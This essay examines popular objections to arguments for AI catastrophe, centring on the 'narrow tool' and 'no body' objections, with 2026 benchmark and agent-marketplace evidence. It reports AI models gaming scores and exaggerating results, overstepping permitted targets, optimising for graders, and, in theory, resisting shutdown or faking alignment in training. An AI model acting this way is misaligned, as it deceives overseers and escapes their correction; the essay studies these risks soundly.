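# Common Objections to AI Catastrophe Arguments and How Safety Researchers Answer Them

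## The argument for AI catastrophe and the points where objections meet it

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of human extinction, mass death or the permanent loss of human control. AI safety researchers, who work in AI companies, universities and independent institutes, try to prevent it. Sceptics doubt that it is likely or that it deserves priority now, though many of them worry about other harms from AI. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics have developed the case for concern at book length, while sceptics have mostly answered in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. For instance, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told a newspaper in 2024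 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative".

Objections to the argument for AI catastrophe tend to be short, and a few recur: AI systems are only narrow tools, they have no bodies, people can test them and switch them off, and engineers have made dangerous technologies safe before. Each contradicts one claim in a longer argument, so it is hard to judge how much any of them would settle without seeing that argument.

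### The argument step by step

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out that argument in order to look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) Her outline has three parts and concerns systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The third part covers both the power of such systems and, without quite stating it, people's failure to stop them. With those two claims separated, the argument runs:

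1. People build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of these systems have goals that their designers did not intend and that conflict badly with human interests.
3. These systems gain the means to act on their goals against human opposition.
4. People fail to correct the problem in time.

The case for step 1 is partly commercial. Companies have reason to build agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or code, because a system that can work out how to reach an objective saves its user the planning. Training might also produce goal-seeking that nobody asked for. Grace adds a more theoretical reason, the "coherence" arguments. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. Because these preferences are circular, the system could keep trading one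 fruit for another forever, which gives it some reason to revise them and pursue something more consistently. Grace is not sure this pressure pushes the system in any particular direction, since it might decide to value oranges and pears equally, and its preferences would still be circular.

Step 2 rests on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. A similar problem arises when a legislature writes a rule, company lawyers find a reading that satisfies the words but defeats the purpose, and the legislature patches the rule. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes the AI version in the same terms in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Developers give a system a main goal G and a safety specification S, presumably in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve G under every reading of S, nothing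 goes wrong. If G and S conflict, the system searches for a reading of S that permits it to achieve G, and a more capable system is better at this search. Legislatures can patch a rule many times, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch a specification for a superintelligence, a system better than the best humans at every mental task.

A good specification would not be enough either, because engineers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. A system may learn a goal other than the one they intended, which would make it misaligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety theorist, argued that human value is "fragile", so that leaving out one ingredient, such as boredom, would lead to a future nobody wants, perhaps the same perfect moment repeated without end. Grace replies that a system might learn human values from data as well as image generators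 learn faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on huge numbers of photographs almost never do. She acknowledges that a system that understood its situation could act out the intended goal during training while holding another, and a close fit to the data would then be no evidence of what it would do later. Much of the disagreement over step 2 is about whether training produces such systems.

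Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Arguments for AI catastrophe use it to explain why an odd goal could be dangerous. A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, as would a robot that sorts the post. The need for resources can also create conflict between agents whose goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but they would compete for energy if it ran short.

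The AI researcher Yann LeCun finds the coffee example absurd because, he argues, engineers talented enough to build such a robot would have to be astonishingly careless to leave out the obvious safeguards. Grace objects that seeking power is often not worth the effort. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help a little, but gaining control would be so difficult that she never considers it. On this view, instrumental convergence gives a system *a* reason to seek power, but the strength of that reason depends on how easily the system could get it. Step 2 therefore depends on step 3 more than a numbered list suggests.

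Grace gives two routes for step 3. Systems might gain overwhelming abilities quickly, for instance by repeatedly improving their own design, or they might gradually gather money and influence because they outcompete people. Large numbers of systems could partly substitute for the exceptional ability that the first route relies on. Bengio notes that a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a single trained system at once.

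Step 4 uses instrumental convergence again. In their reconstruction of the usual reasoning, Swoboda and colleagues note that people would probably discover the unintended goal only once the system was in use, and would then try to shut the system down or change its goal. A capable system with that goal has reason to resist both. People can recover from most engineering failures by noticing them, learning from them and trying again, but Step 4 amounts to the claim that they could not recover from at least one failure of a powerful misaligned system.

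### Where the objections land

People who object that AI systems are narrow tools reject step 1, since they hold that a tool for translation or route-finding has no goals of its own to go wrong. Those who object that AI has no body reject step 3, arguing that such a system cannot affect the physical world, whatever it pursues. Others dispute step 4 by pointing to testing, the off switch or the record of earlier technologies, each of which they take as a reason to expect that people will catch the failure, or survive it and do better next time. Fewer popular objections address step 2, but LeCun rejects it when he argues that nobody has reason to build a drive for control into a machine. Mitchell also rejects it, because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

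Specialists spread their doubts differently across the argument. Of the sixteen weaknesses in Grace's post, two concern whether systems will have goals, four concern whether the goals will be bad, and nine concern whether the systems could overpower humanity. The remaining one applies to the whole argument. Grace suggests that most of the reasoning still holds if "AI system" is replaced with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause real trouble, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Perhaps that is because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or consistent enough. Grace argues that, in that case, the original argument should mention those differences and show that they matter.

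Some objections dispute how much priority the risk deserves rather than any of the four steps. Critics argue that the danger may be real but too far away to work on, or that talking about it may distract from harms AI already causes. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, by an AI researcher, calls the risk "absolutely real" but distant enough that work on capabilities and safety should continue. The usual answer to "too far away" is that distance matters only relative to how long preparations take. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems themselves, and Bengio adds that laws, regulators and treaties need years or decades.

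Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compiled one of the fullest catalogues of objections. He sorts them under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical list is the longest, with thirteen entries. His replies are brief. He answers "we can always just turn it off" in two sentences, which compare a misbehaving AI to a computer virus. He is openly partisan and likens scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial, though he acknowledges that as a safety researcher he would gain from the field's growth. The heading "biased objections" is the least helpful, since a person with a financial interest in AI may still have a sound argument.

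*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post by the pseudonymous author odd-anon on the discussion site LessWrong, instead groups objections by the point at which they depart from the argument. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence will not arrive, or not for a very long time. "How-skeptics" think it could not take over, "why-skeptics" think it would not try, and "solvabilists" think people will solve the problem in time. "Anthropociders" accept that AI might replace humanity and think this would be good. Comparing the two catalogues with the four steps shows that the common objections fit any single scheme only loosely.

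| Objection | Step it denies | Heading in Yampolskiy | Group in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is only a tool | 1 | Technical | Why-skeptics |
| It will not seek power unless someone programs it to | 2 | Technical | Why-skeptics |
| It has no body | 3 | Technical | How-skeptics |
| People can switch it off | 4 | Technical | How-skeptics |
| Engineers solve problems like this | 4 | Miscellaneous | Solvabilists |
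| It is too far away | None (priority) | Priorities | Fizzlers |

The objections have persisted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, still has separate sections on "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body".

### What it takes to block the argument, and to prove it

The catastrophe happens only if all four steps hold, so a sceptic needs to refute only one. If nobody ever builds capable systems with goals, for example, it doesn't matter how hard alignment is. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, makes this argument in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes. He says doomsday scenarios "involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and a break anywhere in the sequence prevents the disaster. Safety researchers have to defend every step. If they show that a system without a body could pay people to act for it, they remove one objection to step 3, but the other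 steps remain as uncertain as before.

An objection that casts doubt on a premise without refuting it also weakens the argument, because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided a similar argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the exercise round and ask how humanity might survive. Science might hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful. The world might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no cause to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each works, given that the ones before it have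 failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄).

Give each safeguard a 50% chance and the result is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. (Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years.)

Either side can use the formula. If there are four of Shermer's contingencies and each has an even chance, the result is also 6.25%. People disagree about the numbers that go in, and Cappelen and colleagues offer no measurements, only reasons to think that each safeguard faces serious trouble. Their calculation is more useful as a check on consistency. For example, someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never appear must also be at least 75% sure that good goals or good oversight would save us if it did, or the total risk rises above 5%. Each safeguard must also be judged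 on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. If alignment has failed, overseers face systems working against them, so an estimate based on how well oversight works on cooperative systems will be too hopeful.

Cappelen and colleagues also say their framing puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now explain how humanity survives. A sceptic can fairly answer that changing the framing adds no new evidence.

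Refuting one step of the argument above does not refute every argument for AI catastrophe. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), from Grace's research group AI Impacts, includes only one argument of that form. Another is that AI could speed up the development of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them, even if no AI system is misaligned. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had an AI system meant for finding medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. That system was narrow, so this danger remains even if the narrowness objection to step 1 is entirely correct. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower path, in which smaller AI-related harms weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. However, AI Impacts warns that several of its ten arguments use different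 concepts to reach the same scenario, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Uncertainty and precaution

Bengio does not think anyone can prove the steps or needs to. His general reply to sceptics is that when there is a plausible case for danger and the stakes include extinction, "we should aim to have very strong evidence" before deciding there is nothing to worry about. This is a form of the precautionary principle, which treats uncertainty as a reason for care, and he applies it to timing in particular. He recalls that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers thought such abilities were decades away, so he gives little weight to anyone's confidence that the next advance is distant.

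Sceptics answer that the possibility of disaster is easy to establish, because almost any large undertaking might end badly. One of AI Impacts' ten arguments is that AI will have large effects and that large effects bring large risks. The group's own counterargument is that small acts can also have enormous consequences, in which case "perhaps we should never leave the house". Yampolskiy quotes a version of the precautionary principle that calls for precautions even where the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. Taken literally, a rule that broad also counts against delaying AI, because people might die whom new medicines would have saved. Bengio acknowledges this drawback, but would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than gamble everything on finding it sooner.

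Safety researchers defend precaution in different ways. Yampolskiy suggests at one point that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against scepticism. Critics call this Pascal's wager, after the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the right bet however slim the evidence. Such reasoning would justify almost anything. Bengio rejects it, saying that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable and that the chances he has in mind are not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, but concedes that such opinions are not enough on their own to drive policy. AI Impacts is more doubtful of expert forecasts, noting that it knows of no group of experts that has demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

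Bengio's version of precaution therefore still depends on the four steps, although it requires much less than proof of them. To answer him, a sceptic has to argue that at least one step is very improbable, not just unproven. How improbable it must be depends on how burdensome the precaution is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction could easily justify more testing without justifying a worldwide ban on AI research.

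## The objection that AI systems are narrow tools

Someone who calls AI systems "narrow" may mean that each one does a single kind of task, as a translation program only translates. They may mean that a system has no goals of its own and only carries out its user's. Or they may mean that current methods of building AI will never lead to general ability. These claims are independent. A system could do thousands of kinds of task without having any goals, and a method that never leads to general ability could still produce a system that pursues goals well enough to be dangerous.

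Each claim rejects the first step of the argument for catastrophe, that people build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals. In conversation, people often switch between the claims. A sceptic who loses the argument about single tasks moves on to the one about goals, when the safety researcher may think they have already answered the whole objection.

### "It only does one kind of task"

The simplest version of the objection is that no AI system could take control away from people, because each system does one kind of task and is useless outside it. Taking control would require many abilities at once, such as planning, programming, persuading people and handling money.

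In the 2010s the first premise was true of nearly every AI system in use. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists technologies called AI, including systems that predict the shape of a protein, choose good moves in Go, translate text, transcribe speech and match photographs of the same face. The Go and translation programs could not do each other's tasks. Bender, a linguist and a critic of the AI industry, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the shared label helps companies suggest that one technology can do everything on the list.

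Her point about the label still holds, since a better protein model is little evidence of where chatbots are heading. But large language models, which she counts as one technology among many, now do many tasks that used to need separate programs. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a single system that fills in tax forms, updates customer records, researches subjects online, analyses scientific data, and builds and tests websites. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems in the field.

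A sceptic can answer that the model may handle a long list of tasks only because the company trained it on each kind of work, and that it would be as helpless as the old Go programs if it met something new. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize organisation launched in March 2026, addresses this possibility fairly directly. It consists of small turn-based games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions at each step. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the rules are or what counts as winning. The player has to work all this out by trying things, and then plan a way to the goal.

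Scoring depends on how many actions a system takes to complete each level. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

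Those figures are for the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also runs an adapted setup that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises the history when it grows too long. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. The difference is large because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their past reasoning. OpenAI explains in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that discarding this reasoning and cutting off older history had made it hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to learn as it played. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike, and because it thinks a truly general system should cope with it.

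Some of the models' apparent narrowness in early 2026 therefore came from the software around them. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that had a model express each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it, without any retraining. A sceptic could fairly say that the people who designed the procedure supplied part of the model's generality. That is harder to say of GPT-6 Astra, which devised its own algebraic shorthand for keeping track of the games. When ARC Prize let it write code, it also built its own tools. In a maze game, it wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols.

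In the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

None of this amounts to general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it does. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-life situations. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, calls the result impressive but asks how robust the ability is and expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". His doubt is about how far the ability extends, and it does not support the idea that the system does only one kind of task.

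### "It has no goals of its own"

The argument about goals is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on a system's abilities being narrow. Its premises are that an AI system has no wishes of its own and only does what its user asks, and that something without wishes has no reason to gather power or resist being stopped. On this view, any danger must come from the people using the system, as with a car. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly objects to treating AI as something like a separate species. AI experts are divided between those who picture AI as a controllable tool and those who picture it as an agent that might escape control.

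Safety researchers usually reply without claiming that the system has wishes. Suppose a company trains a system on tasks that take hundreds of steps and rewards it only when the task is finished. Along the way it meets unforeseen obstacles, such as a failed password, a missing file or a changed website. If it stops at the first obstacle it gets no reward, so training strengthens whatever leads it to find another way. After many such tasks, the system keeps working towards an outcome and changes its methods when something blocks it.

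In this argument, "goal-directed" only has to mean that the best way to predict a system's behaviour is to assume it will do whatever leads to a particular outcome. A chess program feels nothing about losing, yet the best way to predict its moves is to assume it will do whatever leads to checkmate, including defending its queen. Nobody has to program the defence of the queen as a separate aim. Safety researchers reply that a system trained on long tasks will behave the same way across a much wider range of tasks, and that the argument for catastrophe depends only on this behaviour.

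If so, the premise that a system only does what its user asks is wrong in one respect. The user sets the goal and leaves the system to choose the means, and it may choose means the user would have forbidden.

This already happens on a small scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models struggled and began repeating almost identical training runs, so that chance variation would eventually produce a better score. The models wrote in their work records that this would inflate the results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Incoherence would count against the safety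 researchers' reply, since an incoherent model isn't steering towards anything, but the behaviour still favoured a higher score over what Epoch had asked for.

In a similar test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time.

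On the same test GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time, which sceptics can cite as evidence that overreach is an ordinary fault that a developer can find and remove between one model and the next. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in detail, doubts that the problem has gone. He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it, and judges it "pretty misaligned". His verdict is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it rests on use and on other people's reports, but OpenAI's test covers only one kind of situation in which a model might overreach.

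In their best answer, sceptics accept all of this but point out that the goals are short-lived. A system that works around a missing file to finish a report has nothing left to pursue once it delivers the report. The arguments for catastrophe involve systems that keep a goal long enough to plan against people, and neither Epoch's experiment nor OpenAI's shows a model carrying a goal of its own from one task to the next.

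Instrumental convergence applies in principle even to short tasks, since a system with a report due on Friday has a reason to stay on until then. But Grace's point that seeking power is often not worth the effort is stronger when a task ends within days. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how long the tasks become. An agent that runs a company's purchasing for a year has more to gain from money, access and staying in operation than one that writes a report, and companies are trying to build agents that can do longer tasks.

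### What a tool can do without goals

Even if the argument about goals succeeded, it would show only that a system won't cause a disaster on its own initiative. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, once relied on a version of it. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model, and he intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* Carlini (2025) says that he was "right for the wrong reasons", which he thinks is worse than being wrong for the right ones. GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, so its harmlessness was no evidence about the later models that the people he had gone to argue with were worried about.

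Carlini's main concern is that language models lower the cost of attacks such as spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a particular victim and then poses as their bank, their boss or a friend in trouble. This works much better than mass emails, but it takes a person hours or days, so it is profitable only against valuable targets. A language model can do the research in minutes and keep up a long correspondence with every victim at once. Unlike a human scammer, it also won't come to object to robbing pensioners. Carlini notes that models had become about a hundred times cheaper in three years.

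Carlini applies the same reasoning to surveillance. Governments can already record most of what people do, but they have needed staff to make sense of the recordings. Staff cost money, and occasionally one refuses the work or tells a journalist. A model that reads everything removes both the expense and the possibility of refusal. It would make mistakes, but Carlini doubts that those in power would mind wrongly flagging one person in a few thousand.

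Misplaced trust in AI systems causes harm even without malice. A person given a job beyond their ability will usually say so and then learn, but the models Carlini describes fail without any warning. Companies use them anyway because they are cheap, for instance to screen tenants and job applicants, who never learn why they were rejected. He expects the harm to be spread thinly, perhaps a billion dollars across a few hundred million people. Epoch's experiment suggests that this worry is still reasonable. The models' write-ups exaggerated both their results and their originality, and researchers had to check each claim by hand.

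Most of these harms fall well short of catastrophe. Carlini distinguishes them from "Doom", though he places both on one spectrum and thinks people worried about either should be allies. Further along the spectrum, he puts an individual who makes a biological weapon using a system more knowledgeable than any human expert. That could cause mass death even if the system had no goals of its own. A sceptic who says "it's only a tool" would also have to argue that such tools will stay weak or that people will keep them out of the wrong hands, and neither follows from the absence of goals.

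However, the misuse argument does little to support the case about misaligned systems. The two risks also call for different precautions, since controlling who can use a model matters a great deal for preventing misuse but hardly at all for preventing harm from a misaligned model.

### "These methods will never get there"

The remaining claim is about the future, so no list of present abilities can settle it. Its most careful version starts with how companies train their systems. Current methods work best where a computer can easily check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. General ability also includes work that nobody can check this way, such as deciding which question is worth asking. The argument is that progress on checkable work does not carry over to this other work, so more training of the same sort will produce better specialists but never a general intelligence.

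In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

Epoch's experiment is the most detailed evidence on the sceptics' side. The group took a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then chose two models that had never seen the paper describing the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch told them to invent something better than a strong existing method and to do all the work themselves, from the first idea to the final analysis.

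Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after equal time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to the model. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still did not match the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding that method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

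AI models also fall short at ordinary office work, though by less. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues write that benchmark scores can look much better than this because test designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people and prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train for the test.

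This evidence shows that AI systems cannot yet do certain things, but the claim requires that they remain unable to do them. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as "exceptionally fast" and believe that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The systems were also compared with a successful published method, which most human researchers would probably not have matched with the same computing time. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgment, and leaves open how soon better training might overcome them. It adds that shortages of computing power, or the need for data from real-world experiments, could still slow progress even after that.

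The chasm does not fully explain Epoch's result either, because the models failed even though the task had a numerical score and so was checkable. In a contest to train a small image-recognition system as fast as possible, by contrast, earlier models mostly shortened the training schedule but Fable introduced new ideas, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. One possible reason for the difference is that attempts in that contest are quick and use few resources, whereas each experiment in Epoch's task used up a noticeable part of the budget. If so, the obstacle is partly the time and resources needed to get feedback, which could fall.

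Two other findings weigh against a fixed ceiling. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models are the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game, which addresses a long-standing complaint from critics that models stop learning once their training ends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, finds that the skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

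The meaning of "present methods" also changes over time. Marcus argued for years that AI would need symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit representations of objects and rules, and he regards GPT-6 Astra's use of them as vindication. Someone who agrees with him can say that the old methods did hit a limit and that companies got past it by changing them. This may be right as history, but it offers little reassurance, because the catastrophe argument depends on whether very capable systems arrive, regardless of whether anyone calls their methods new.

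A catastrophe may also not require the abilities that models still lack. Success at breaking into a computer is very easy to check, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A system with poor research judgment could still be very dangerous in areas like this. But outmanoeuvring people for months while they adapt is the kind of open-ended work that agents now do badly. Sceptics who point to the gap in performance between checkable and open-ended tasks have their strongest case against that scenario.

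Evidence from 2026 has overturned the claim that an AI system does only one kind of task. It has also weakened the claim that AI systems have no goals of their own, since agents now pursue goals over many steps using methods nobody requested. Whether they will develop lasting goals is still disputed, as is the claim that present methods cannot lead to general ability. Defenders of the latter claim have good evidence of what agents fail to do today, but much less evidence that these failures will last.

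## The objection that AI has no physical means of action

A system that pursues goals over many steps is still a program running on a computer, and many people don't see how a program could hurt anyone. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online post meant to help people answer this objection, opens with a typical version. The sceptic argues that a strong AI can do very little in the real world unless someone puts it inside robot bodies, and that nothing confined to the internet could cause human extinction.

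The objection has three premises. The first is that a catastrophe involves physical events, since people have to die or lose control over what happens to them. The second is that only something with a body can cause physical events, and the third is that AI systems have no bodies. If all three are true, step 3 of the argument for catastrophe fails, whatever goals the systems have.

Safety researchers mostly dispute the claim that an AI needs a body to affect the world. *Memetic Judo #2* credits the writer Karl von Wendt with the reply that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, who can't invade another country on his own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders.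 It gives the example of a crime boss who keeps running his organisation from prison, and argues that an AI could likewise get outside help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking.

### How far the comparison with human leaders goes

The comparison with a dictator is right in one respect, which is that physical harm can begin with a person or system that takes no physical action. A dictator who orders an invasion contributes only words to it, and a language model can also produce words.

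Dictators and imprisoned crime bosses act through other people, but they are a poor guide to what an AI system could get people to do. Soldiers obey a dictator partly because they expect other soldiers to obey and to punish anyone who doesn't. He has usually spent years appointing allies who would fall with him. The crime boss built his organisation before he went to prison, and the people outside remember what happens to informers. A prisoner with a telephone but no gang has little power over anyone outside, and an AI system sending orders from an unfamiliar account is not much better placed. It has no office and no reputation, and nobody else stands to lose if it fails.

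A closer comparison may be an employer whom the worker never meets. Businesses pay strangers to carry parcels and photograph houses, without needing their loyalty or fear. MIRI relies on something like this when it argues that an AI with internet access could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. An AI would have some advantages over a human employer, since it could correspond with thousands of people at once. But employers get only limited obedience. Someone who will deliver a parcel for $25 won't start a war for the same amount, so this comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one with the dictator.

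The evidence is also easy to misread if one ignores who wanted the outcome. In some cases a person uses AI for their own ends. In others, an agent follows its operator's instructions and involves other people because the task requires it. The argument about misalignment concerns systems that act against their operators, and hardly any documented case clearly shows this. A case in which a system did what someone asked can still show that a program's output can lead to events in the physical world, but it is not evidence that a system would cause such events against people's wishes.

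### Paying or persuading people

To act through people, an AI system needs a way to reach them, something to offer them, and a way to check that they did what it asked. The people do all the physical work, and they may refuse, do the job badly, or report the system to the police.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, supplies all of these things in one place. In early December 2026 its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, carried the slogan "Give your AI a body" and listed more than 787,000 profiles. An agent or a person posts a task, a price and the proof required, such as a photograph. People apply, the poster picks one, and the payment stays in escrow until the poster approves the proof. The tasks are small and sometimes odd. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who tried to join the site, mentions checking that a shop's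 address exists, holding up a street sign for a photograph, and finding a tree that looks thirsty and watering it.

The 787,000 profiles show how many people have offered to work, not how much work is available. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every listing publicly visible on 20 February 2026 and found 303. The site advertised 12,049, apparently because it counted each opening separately, and one listing might have 500 openings. Posters had submitted 99 of the 303 listings through a software connection instead of the website. This is weak evidence that AI agents posted them, because a person can also use such a connection and an agent can also operate a website.

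The site marked 37 of the listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker places filled, so the posters may have closed them without hiring anyone. The other two showed at least one place filled, but Mehta and Deshkumar do not report whether an agent posted either one.

By late spring more work was on offer, but agents still posted little of it. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Excluding advertisements and posts by people offering their own services left 779 real tasks. The platforms labelled 676 of the posters as human, 72 (about 9%) as agents or bots, and the rest as "other". More than half of the 779 tasks were already marked "cancelled".

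Even the figure of 72 is uncertain, because users or the platforms supply the labels. In February, RentAHuman had labelled 300 of 303 posters as human, including everyone who used a software connection. The 72 listings also came from only 20 display names. Three-quarters of the 72 listings asked for physical action, against 45% of the listings labelled human, as one would expect if agents hire people for what software can't do. However, YeckehZaare chose which features to emphasise after seeing the data, and many of the agents' listings were for one kind of work, research fieldwork.

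Neither study could observe finished work, and RentAHuman's front page gives no total for it, so the number of agents' tasks that people have completed is unknown and could be very small. Futurism reported that, within a week, people looking for remote jobs had overrun the board meant for agents' tasks.

A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the best-known market for AI employers consists mostly of humans hiring, or trying to hire, other humans. But the market has plenty of willing workers. The 303 listings in February drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, for a median payment of $25 per worker. If capable agents with money began posting large numbers of tasks, they would find many people ready to do them.

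Reece Rogers of WIRED offered himself for hire to AI agents at $5 an hour, and none contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for tasks himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. Rogers found this off-putting, and he earned nothing in two days. Adi appears to have been following instructions to promote its operator's business, without much skill.

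Mehta and Deshkumar also considered who was behind the listings, and found direct evidence of people using the site's software connections to automate fraud. They found only hints of agents acting beyond what their owners had approved, such as an account named "Clawdia" that wanted an urgent delivery, and they could not rule out that a person was in control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, cautions that researchers would need to repeat such measurements on other platforms, and over time, to know how common either kind of use is.

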